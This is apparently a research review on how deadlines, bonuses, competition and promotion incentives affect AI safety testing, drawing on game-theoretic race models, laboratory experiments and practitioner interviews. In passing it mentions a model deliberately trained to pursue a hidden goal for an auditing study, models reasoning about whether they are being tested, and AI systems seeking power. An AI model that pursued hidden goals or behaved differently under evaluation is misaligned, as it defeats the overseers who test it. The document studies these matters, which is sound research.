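Suppose C is 4, Q1 is 2, and each developer expects the other to be honest about delays. A developer with an unrealistic deadline loses 2 if she takes a shortcut. If she admits the delay, she loses 4 when her colleague has a realistic deadline. When 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, she would lose an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 by admitting the delay, so she takes the shortcut. When 60% are unrealistic, she would lose an average of only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so she admits the delay. Her choice changes when the share of unrealistic deadlines, p, reaches 1 −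 Q1/C, which is 50% here.

Below this threshold, developers take a shortcut every time they get an unrealistic deadline, so tighter schedules mean more shortcuts. Above it, shortcuts can disappear. Austin concluded that managers could improve quality by setting very tight deadlines, because there is little stigma in missing a deadline that most people miss. Adding slack can lead to more shortcuts. For example, cutting the share of unrealistic deadlines from 60% to 40% may take a team from no shortcuts to shortcuts on 40% of its assignments. According to INFORMS, Austin suggested keeping two sets of dates, with extra time in the planning estimates and less in the deadlines given to developers.

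Very tight deadlines make honesty possible but do not guarantee it. Taking shortcuts remains a stable outcome at every value of p, because a developer who expects her colleague to hide delays will look bad if she admits her own. Austin expected developers to settle on honesty above the threshold because both are better off that way. When Basten and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, shortcuts generally became less common as p rose but did not vanish at the threshold.

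The developers must also care about quality. If Q1 were zero, honesty would be stable only if every deadline were unrealistic. Raising Q1 from 2 to 3 would lower the threshold from 50% to 25%. Managers could also lower the threshold without tightening deadlines by reducing the career penalty, C. Cutting C from 4 to 3.2 lowers it to 37.5%. Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, pointed out that if admitting a delay carried almost no penalty, developers might always claim to need more time. He suggested regular code reviews, which make a lone shortcut easier to detect. He also thought the model had no practical use, because nobody can estimate the penalties.

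The launch of an AI model differs from Austin's setting in two ways. Lateness loses its stigma in his model because the manager compares two colleagues who are both late. A frontier developer that misses a public launch date is compared with its rivals, whose customers won't care that its staff often miss deadlines. Austin's result is therefore more relevant to internal milestones than to public dates. He also assumed that an employee who admits a delay gets the time to do good work. If executives launch on the planned day anyway, a tester who admits a delay leaves a record of the problem but gets no more time.

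Testers also have an option that Austin left out. They can finish on time and state what they could not establish, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra. Such a caveat prevents a hidden shortcut, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for a launch.

### Races between rival teams

Competition can put pressure on a whole company, including the managers who set its deadlines. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; also in *AI and Society*, 2016) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI.

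Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity", which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

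Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × enmity. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ/(n × enmity),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five cuts the risk to 20%.

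Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close skimps to stay ahead. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

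Newer work gives some support to the concern about the number of competing companies. According to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

The result about information looks less secure once companies can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. Two companies continually choose a speed, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Equally capable companies can both pause if they are slightly above the safe level, but they race if they are far above it. Pausing is easier to sustain when safety research moves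 faster, the danger is greater, or the companies care more about the future. Both companies may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace. In the 2013 model, by contrast, ignorance of capabilities makes teams safer. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make deals, whereas a company that pauses only if its rival does too needs to see whether the rival has paused. Secrecy may therefore make a race safer when nobody can stop it, but make it harder to agree to slow down.

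Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so the team that caused it suffers no more than its rivals. Liability and damage to reputation would make that team suffer more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which the risk-taker bears the loss. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes its rules. In each round, each of two companies chooses either a safe step, which costs money and advances it by 1, or an unsafe step, which advances it by 1.5 and adds to its own risk of a setback. The company in the lead at the end wins a prize.

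If both companies always play safe, each can expect 59 points. A company that always plays unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6 points if it avoids a setback, but a setback leaves it with nothing. A company therefore gains by abandoning safety unless its risk of a setback is at least 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, the companies may settle on either safe or unsafe play. Above 92.1%, safe play is the only stable outcome. These figures apply to companies that commit to one strategy for the whole race. A smaller prize would give them less reason to take risks. The analysis suggests that liability can prevent a race, but a modest fine would do little when the prize is large.

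Many race models also simplify how safety improves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that all developers learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate. It then sketches an extension in which spending on safety research speeds up this learning, with diminishing returns. In that version, a company can become safer by waiting longer or by spending more, so competition to launch early need not reduce safety as much.

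### Commercial reasons to do safety work

In the 2013 race model, precautions lower the risk of disaster but always make a team less likely to win. A company that sells AI products may instead gain customers by being careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome of competition.

How much a developer gains from reliability may depend on its place in the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a language model provider and several competing firms that build products on its model. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The provider could invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit of making its model safer. Frontier developers are in the provider's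 position when they sell access to their models. Tsoy's examples of harm were toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, which customers may notice fairly quickly. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Regulation can strengthen incentives to invest in safety, but a poorly designed rule can weaken them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a general developer, which builds a model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. If regulators set a weak safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can spend very little on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard. In one worked case, the final product was less safe than it would have been without the rule.

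Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at which kinds of safety research companies have commercial reasons to do. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each type of research, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

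The largest group, 39% of the papers, covered better ways to train models on human feedback. Researchers first developed the main technique to make AI safer, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful. Another 13% covered robustness, which means keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar situations or under attack. Businesses need this before they can use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Only 4% dealt directly with the tendency of AI systems to seek power, and some methods of reducing that tendency could make a product less capable. None of the companies' papers that met the criteria covered risks from interactions between several AI systems.

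The pattern fits a commercial explanation, but published papers are an imperfect measure of what companies do. For example, a company may keep robustness research secret to avoid helping attackers. Nearly a quarter of the papers were about explaining the inner workings of models. Delaney and colleagues thought this work might owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to general corporate incentives. They left company values out of their wider analysis because they were unsure how these affected the choice of topics, and because companies might become more profit-driven as more money was at stake.

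Tests for dangerous abilities made up 11% of the papers. A company has good commercial reasons to develop these tests, since a pass can reassure customers and satisfy regulators. But because the benefits come from passing, the company also has a reason to make the tests too easy. Delaney and colleagues noted that paying outsiders to design the tests only partly solves this problem, because companies may prefer outsiders whose tests are lenient. They recommended that governments and philanthropists also fund this work, however much companies spend on it.

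## Experiments and field measurements on goals, bonuses and time pressure

Researchers have tested economic models' assumptions about how people respond to goals, bonuses and deadlines in studies of students, bank loan officers, auditors and programmers. No published experiment appears to have varied the goals, pay or deadlines of AI safety testers, so the closest evidence comes from people who do similar tasks elsewhere, such as reporting a result, checking someone's work or approving a risk.

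### Goals and overstated results

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting in 1990 and concluded that people with a specific, difficult goal usually perform better than people told to do their best. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) looked at what people do when they miss such a goal.

In each of seven rounds, researchers gave 154 undergraduates seven letters and one minute to make as many words as possible. They told 57 of the students to do their best. Another 44 had a goal of nine words per round but no payment for meeting it, and the other 53 had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. Nine words was the 90th percentile in a pilot study, so most students were bound to miss the goal in most rounds.

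Afterwards, the students checked their own words against a dictionary and reported, for each round, whether they had made nine. They put their workbooks and reports in separate sealed boxes, and students with a bonus paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. The students had no reason to think anyone could compare the two documents, but each student's final set of letters was unique, so the researchers could match a report to a workbook without learning whose they were.

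Of the students told to do their best, 10.5% falsely claimed at least once to have made nine words, compared with 22.7% of those with the unpaid goal and 30.2% of those with the paid one. The difference between the two goal groups could be chance. The evidence that unpaid goals increased false claims is also weak, because it compares 10 students out of 44 with 6 out of 57, and the difference only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.048). The goals did not clearly improve performance. Students averaged 5.5 valid words without a goal, 5.8 with the unpaid goal and 6.2 with the paid one, differences that could also be chance. Schweitzer and colleagues thought that one minute left little room to work harder.

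Students made false claims most often when they had just missed the goal. When they had made eight valid words, they claimed nine in 15% of cases without a goal, 34% with the unpaid goal and 48% with the paid goal. Most students never overstated anything, and only one took money (one dollar) for a round they had admitted missing. Schweitzer and colleagues inferred that people find a small misstatement easier to justify than a large one.

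Safety thresholds can put a tester in the same position, with a result that narrowly fails. However, the students marked their own work in private, and the researchers expected goals to do less damage where other people can see the results. A developer can remove much of the temptation by keeping the raw test data and having someone else score it, but this would not stop a tester from choosing an easier test.

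Frontier developers set one launch goal after another, which may also matter. *The Dark Side of Consecutive High Performance Goals* describes a laboratory experiment based on the idea that consecutive high goals wear down the self-control people need to stay honest. Large replication attempts have since cast doubt on whether self-control wears down this way, so the mechanism is uncertain.

### The dispute over goal setting

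Two of the researchers behind the word experiment joined Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman to write a broader critique of goal setting, *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). They accepted that specific, challenging goals motivate people, but argued that these two features are often the cause when goals do harm. A specific goal can draw attention away from everything it leaves out, and a challenging one gives people a reason to cheat when they fall short.

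Company scandals were part of the case against goals. Schweitzer and colleagues had already cited the American retailer Sears, which set difficult goals for its car-repair advisers in the early 1990s. Regulators in California found that its repair shops had done unnecessary work 90% of the time, and the company's chairman admitted that the goals had contributed to this.

Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* that their critics relied on anecdotes. The critics answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, where they compared goals to a potent medication that managers should prescribe carefully and monitor closely. Latham and Locke (2009) then discussed in *Science and Ethics* what should count as evidence against goal setting.

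Locke and Latham's objection to using the scandals as evidence is reasonable, because cases like Sears, or the later one at the bank Wells Fargo, don't show how many companies set equally hard targets without trouble. The word-game experiment avoids this problem because it had a comparison group, but it measured only small lies about the game.

The two sides also disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Locke and Latham claim that harder goals improve performance only when people are committed to the goal, able to reach it and free of conflicting goals. An engineer who must both meet a launch date and test a model thoroughly has conflicting goals, so hundreds of favourable studies provide little evidence about how a harder goal would affect her work. Goals have also failed to raise productivity on some complex tasks, possibly because they discourage people from experimenting,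 and looking for unknown faults in a new AI model is a complex task that requires experimenting.

### Bonuses for approving and refusing risk

A bank loan officer, much like a release reviewer, reads a file that other people have prepared and decides whether to take the risk. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, and had them assess real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted.

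The officers worked in sessions of about an hour and reviewed six applications in each. Four were from borrowers who had kept up their payments, one was from a borrower who had defaulted, and one was an application the lender had rejected. The officers didn't know this mix. They made 14,675 decisions. Their only task was to screen applications, so the experiment doesn't test the multitask problem.

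For each session, the researchers randomly assigned one of three bonus schemes. The baseline was a weak bonus that paid a little for approving a good loan and half as much for any refusal. An outcome bonus paid well for approving good loans and penalized approving bad ones. A volume bonus paid for every approval. The table gives the terms in rupees (Rs) and the officers' average results when they were paid their bonuses immediately and had no stake of their own to lose.

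| | Weak bonus | Outcome bonus | Volume bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving a good loan | Rs 20 | Rs 50 | Rs 20 |
| Pay for approving a bad loan | Rs 0 | −Rs 100 | Rs 20 |
| Pay for refusing | Rs 10 | Rs 0 | Rs 0 |
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Defaulting loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Lender's rejects refused | 51% | 48% | 29% |
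| All decisions correct | 64% | 64% | 65% |

The schemes gave officers different reasons to be careful. If the lender's rejects count as bad loans, an officer who approved all six applications under the weak bonus would earn Rs 80, and one with perfect judgement would earn Rs 100. Under the outcome bonus, the first officer would earn nothing and the second Rs 200. Under the volume bonus, the first would earn Rs 120 and the second only Rs 80. These sums were meaningful to the officers, whose median wage was about Rs 125 an hour.

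The volume bonus had the clearest effect. Cole and colleagues estimated that it raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between officers and sessions. The outcome bonus cut approvals of defaulting loans by 11 points in one analysis. A stricter analysis, which also adjusted for lasting differences between individual officers and between loans, estimated a cut of 6 points, which could have been due to chance. Under the outcome bonus, the bank's profit on each approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or nearly 3% of the median loan.

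Overall accuracy was almost the same under all three schemes. Because most applications were good, an officer who approved nearly everything was right as often as one who read carefully, but made a different kind of mistake. A company that judged its reviewers by their share of correct decisions would have missed the effect of the volume bonus.

The volume bonus did not clearly reduce how much officers read, either. Cole and colleagues recorded how many sections of each file an officer opened, and after adjustment the number was about the same as under the weak bonus, even though officers approved more loans. If release reviewers respond in the same way, records of how long they spent on a model would not show that a bonus was leading them to approve more.

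Officers also rated each applicant's credit risk, but nobody paid them for these ratings or checked their accuracy. The researchers concluded that the volume bonus made officers rate the same applicants as safer, but the evidence for this is weak. The ratings rose by 0.145 standard deviations in one analysis, but by only 0.006 after accounting for differences between individual officers and loans.

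#### Later pay and money to lose

Bank regulators often want bonuses paid later, so that staff think about long-term results. In some sessions, the researchers delayed payment by three months. They measured the effect among officers who had to pay Rs 3 for each extra section of a file, out of an allowance they could otherwise keep. These officers spent about Rs 2 on each application under the weak bonus, and Rs 0.8 to Rs 1.2 more under an immediate outcome bonus. When the outcome bonus came three months later, the increase disappeared.

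Delaying the volume bonus may also have made it less harmful. Among the officers who paid for information, an immediate volume bonus reduced the bank's profit by $166 per approved loan, and a delayed one reduced it by $55. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and officers approved nearly as many loans either way. Deferral seems to weaken a bonus even when the bonus rewards care, so it is more useful to defer a launch bonus than a reward for good testing.

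The researchers also tried a version of clawback, in which a company takes back pay after a bad result. They gave officers Rs 200 at the start of a session, which they could lose through bad approvals. Officers read slightly more than under the ordinary outcome bonus, and their approval rate was about 3 points lower, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

#### Character and professional standards

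An officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, a bigger difference than any bonus produced. Even under the volume bonus, which paid nothing for a refusal, officers turned down 16% of applications. Cole and colleagues attributed this partly to officers' concern for their careers and reputations, since younger officers and those from private banks generally read more.

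This gives some support to the view that committed safety staff will resist pressure. But the officers from private banks, who were normally more diligent, cut their reading sharply when they received a volume bonus. Hiring careful people helps, but it may not protect a company from the effects of a badly designed reward.

A volume bonus could even be in the bank's interest. These loans charged 15% to 30% annual interest, so the profit on extra good loans could offset the losses on extra bad ones, and profit per application did not measurably fall across the full set of decisions. Lenient approval is more harmful when each bad approval does more damage. An AI release that caused a disaster could do damage far greater than what a successful release would earn.

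Research on actual lending found a similar effect, which makes the laboratory setting less of a weakness. Agarwal and Ben-David (2012), whom Cole and colleagues cite, studied an American bank that changed how it paid its loan officers, and found that paying them for loan volume led to greater risk-taking and worse loans.

### Time pressure

Shorter deadlines do not always make checking worse. In *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä et al., 2014), 54 participants wrote test cases for software and reviewed requirements, the documents that set out what a program should do. The experiment used a crossover design, in which participants switch between conditions, and produced 97 observations. People under time pressure got more done per unit of time, by 1.28 standard deviations when writing test cases and 0.65 when reviewing requirements.

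The researchers found no significant fall in the total quality or amount of work, and no significant rise in frustration. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest loss. They recommended moderate pressure for limited periods, and only for straightforward, well-structured tasks.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila et al., 2019), a systematic review of 102 papers, found that time pressure raised productivity and lowered quality in most of the high-quality studies. Both effects can occur together. A tester who checks twice as many items an hour but has a third of the time is more efficient, yet checks only two-thirds as many items in total.

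Auditors face a similar problem because their firms budget a set number of hours for each client. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Auditor Attention*, Braun (2000) gave practising auditors a case with errors in a client's accounts. Their main task was to record the number and size of the errors, but they could also notice signs of possible fraud if they thought about what kind of errors these were. Auditors under more time pressure were less sensitive to those signs.

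This kind of loss is hard to see from outside because the auditor finishes the assigned work and the file looks complete. It also helps explain why the software experiment found so little harm. The researchers measured how well participants did a clear task, whereas Braun measured whether people noticed something beyond their task.

Safety testing includes both structured and open-ended work. When people run a fixed set of questions, moderate pressure may simply make them faster. But red-teamers and outside evaluators also have to notice behaviour that nobody told them to look for, such as a model reasoning about whether it is in a test. A developer that shortens testing may still get all its standard scores and mainly lose these unplanned discoveries.

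### An output target and the people who review the work

Pressure on one group of staff can also create work for another. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure this by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

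The company reached its target after ten months. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also became larger, which suggests that people were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

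AI tools filled much of the gap. The share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. Management's chosen measure of success did not reflect any of this.

It is less clear that quality suffered. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick fix than to be followed by a new feature. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but cautioned that these measures miss many defects, including problems that appear slowly as code becomes harder to maintain.

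The study also can't isolate the effect of the target. Output rose by only about 10% at the announcement, and most of the total increase followed each developer's own growing use of AI. The company might have had the same shortage of reviewers if it had introduced the tools without a target. The review figures are trends at a single company, with no similar company for comparison. They are good evidence that checking can fall behind when production speeds up, but weaker evidence that an output target caused it to do so here.

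He and colleagues recommended setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A frontier developer could apply the same idea to safety work by planning the capacity of its testers whenever it plans to train or release more models.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate stayed steady. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The data cover only public code, which companies may handle differently from their private work,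 and contain no information about deadlines or targets.

### What carries over to safety testing

The loan officers both assessed the evidence, as a safety tester does, and made the final decision, as a company's leadership does. Frontier developers usually separate these two jobs. The volume bonus clearly changed the officers' decisions, but there was little sign that it changed how much they read or how they rated the risk. By analogy, the pay of the executives who approve a launch may matter more than the pay of the testers who advise them. The analogy is imperfect because the officers' ratings had no consequences, whereas a tester's report can delay colleagues' work and damage her standing with them.

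The outcome bonus is much harder to copy in AI safety work. More than 90% of the defaults in the loan data came within five months, so a bank soon learns which approvals were mistakes. Serious AI accidents are rarer and may take longer to appear. If a careless reviewer let through a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster at each launch, she would still have a 99% chance of a clean record after ten launches, and would probably receive the same outcome bonus as a careful colleague.

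The size of the effects doesn't carry over to AI developers either. Officers in the experiment responded to bonuses worth an hour or two of wages. Equity at a frontier developer can be worth far more, but most employees have little influence on its value. Safety staff may also care more about the consequences of a mistake than students playing a word game do.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving safety testers a problem with a known answer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed.

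That experiment compared teams with different access to the model and did not test the effects of pressure. The same method would work with randomly assigned deadlines or bonuses. Researchers could count the planted faults each team found and measure how accurately it reported them. A developer could run such a trial on its own staff without deploying a dangerous model.

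## Interviews and surveys of people who work on AI risk

An experiment that varies a bonus for an afternoon cannot reproduce a career in which the same managers set deadlines, award promotions and decide how to respond to a warning. To study those conditions, researchers have to ask people who work in AI companies. Most of their interviewees work in what the industry calls responsible AI, a broad field that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. These employees are more likely to check whether a model treats women and men differently than whether it could help somebody build a weapon. But their position in the company often resembles that of frontier safety testers, because they too examine products that other people want to launch.

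### Staff and time

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in four computer-science databases, and checked only the first 300 results of each query in several others. They then followed citations until they found nothing new. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 studies used surveys. Only two were controlled experiments, so the review mostly covers what practitioners report and contains little causal evidence.

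More than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That makes it one of the most common complaints in the literature, but the count doesn't show how many companies have the problem. Several studies may have used interviews with people from the same few firms, and people who are asked about challenges will usually name some.

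Practitioners described their teams as severely understaffed. Companies tended to assign engineers and data scientists to core model development first, which left few people who could test models for fairness or explain their outputs. Even managers responsible for this work often spent their hiring budgets on product development. Staff then took on tasks outside their formal roles, which many studies identified as a major cause of burnout. Research from 2024 and 2025 found more dedicated jobs, but practitioners still reported that their teams were much smaller than those building the models.

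Testers also had to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams or model developers. Some said they could only check a system for bias superficially, and would have done a deeper analysis with more time. Leadership often resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. These reports of shortened testing rely on the testers' own judgement of how much time was enough.

The shortages could also affect the quality of the findings. Practitioners feared that reviews would turn into box-ticking, and some said colleagues avoided the field and chose work with better resources. In the multitask model, an engineer moves effort from one duty to another, but people can also leave safety work altogether. A company that loses its most capable testers this way may not notice, because the remaining staff still complete the required reviews.

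Startups had more difficulty checking their models for bias than large technology companies, which at least had dedicated teams. People in small firms recognised that they should check, but the need to survive and the pace of development left them little opportunity to do so.

In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on a motivated individual or followed a public embarrassment, but studies since 2023 describe more established procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Deng and colleagues also found several recent studies in which good documentation counted towards some employees' performance ratings, which motivated them to keep doing this laborious work. This fits the multitask model, because documentation is easier to check than careful testing.

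### Rewards for shipping

Product managers set a team's priorities and allocate its resources, so engineers and ethics staff often see them as the people who can hold back a launch. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs about the responsible use of generative AI.

One interviewee, referred to as Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae was worried about companies releasing AI products that nobody could audit, but was also frustrated with the people who block releases. A manager who can't ship can't get promoted, and she is stuck if nobody explains how to fix the problem. Another interviewee, Jack, said that employees see only growth and speed in their performance goals. He wanted management to tell staff that it would also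 measure them on responsibility.

Jae's remark is the most direct evidence in these studies that promotion depends on shipping, and it comes from someone subject to that incentive. But it is one person's account, and the researchers did not compare it with promotion records. In the survey, 37% of respondents said that a lack of incentives made it harder to use generative AI responsibly. More chose a lack of resources (46%) or training (39%), and 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" meant in practice. However, 27% ticked "none", which together with the 77% makes more than 100%, so either some people ticked both a challenge and "none" or one of the numbers is wrong.

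The survey covers a broader group than its title suggests. Smith and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only about half were product managers, and a fifth worked in information technology. Many probably used AI tools at work rather than deciding whether to release a model.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people from six companies whose job was to assess AI risks. The interviews took place between June and August 2022. Interviewees said that companies rewarded research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching products and features. A research scientist explained that a product team might like a proposed safeguard but point out that it would not improve the team's performance rating. An ethics analyst said that their work can "inhibit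 the bottom line and a product launch".

Ethicists and social scientists outside the product teams, who were not subject to the launch incentives, often identified risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this separation, but the interviews also show a weakness in this arrangement. A reviewer without a launch bonus is freer to report a problem, but she may have no power to fix it and must persuade a team that still gains from launching on time. Product teams could also avoid reviews that were optional. A separate safety team therefore needs either some authority over the release or colleagues with their own reasons to act on its findings.

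One research manager had a month to build a dataset for adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The manager had to think of everything that could go wrong, with little time to question the assumptions behind the list. The auditors in Braun's study had a similar problem, as they were less sensitive to signs of fraud when time was short.

The conflict between performance incentives and responsible-AI work is older than generative AI. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, from 19 organisations in late 2019. Most saw a mismatch between their organisation's mission statement and the incentives of its teams and employees. Interviewees most often said that their employer judged them on work that brought in revenue. Performance reviews tended to leave out responsible-AI work, and under time pressure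 people concentrated on short-term goals that were easier to measure. These accounts closely resemble the multitask problem.

### The personal cost of slowing a product

Eleven of the 26 people in the 2019 interviews did responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Rakova and colleagues reported that some volunteers risked their own career progression to do this work. Others had trouble explaining it in their performance reviews, so a volunteer could prevent a scandal at her company and get no credit for it when considered for promotion.

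Whether anyone listened to a concern often depended on the seniority and personal connections of whoever raised it. One data scientist had seen ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the responsible-AI team to communicate, and said that people "weren't open for scrutinization". A few interviewees described stress related to the work. Some of the 26 had left their organisations by October 2020, but the researchers did not say why, so the departures are weak evidence of pressure.

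A 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, concerns the same kind of employee. Its subtitle refers to "the individualization of risk among ethics entrepreneurs", meaning staff who promote ethical practices inside a company. According to a summary by Smith and colleagues, these employees spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources, presented their proposals as product improvements, and pressed to join projects early. Joining early can help them avoid a confrontation, because changing a design is easier than postponing a launch the company has already announced.

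The product managers felt less powerful than their colleagues believed them to be. They described their role as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, and many thought that specialist teams or higher managers were responsible for ethical decisions. One of them, Peter, trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool before it reached him. If engineers defer to the product manager and she defers to someone more senior, everyone may assume that another person has dealt with a concern. Anyone who then insists on a delay lacks a clear mandate, which increases their personal risk.

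Companies may also have a legal reason not to look for problems. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports on interviews with eight people who worked on or taught the engineering of complex systems. The interviews revealed that concern about culpability had discouraged organisations from hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong with a system. A written warning can later show that a company knew about a danger, so a manager who worries about lawsuits may prefer not to have one.

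The same concern probably affected the research. Martelaro and colleagues had personal connections to the 37 people they approached, but got only eight interviews. Two participants asked to see the questions beforehand to make sure they had approval to talk.

### What practitioners say helps

Practitioners often mentioned support from leaders. A product manager called Arjun said that when leaders take responsibility seriously, other employees feel free to raise concerns. The survey also found that people who reported a leadership commitment to responsible AI were more likely to take each of eight precautions, such as protecting private data, testing for bias or auditing an AI tool. Written principles and policies were similarly associated with taking precautions.

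Smith and colleagues wrote that such conditions made some precautions "up to fourteen times more likely", but that overstates the result. The figure is an odds ratio of 14.44 for the link between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. The odds of an action are the number of people who take it divided by the number who don't. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that 43% of people with a policy did, which is between eight and nine times the share. The association is still strong, but the policy may not be the cause. Companies that already do adversarial testing may also be more likely to write policies, and the same respondents reported both the policy and the testing.

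Incentives seemed to matter more for some precautions than for others. Respondents who reported clear incentives were significantly more likely to take six of the eight, including audits. The other two were protecting private data and documenting how a model works, which one person can do with few resources. The researchers suggested that individuals could take small steps like these with little support, but that expensive ones, including delaying a product, required the organisation's backing. This is plausible, but the survey did not cover whether anyone had delayed a product. Only 14% of respondents had done adversarial testing.

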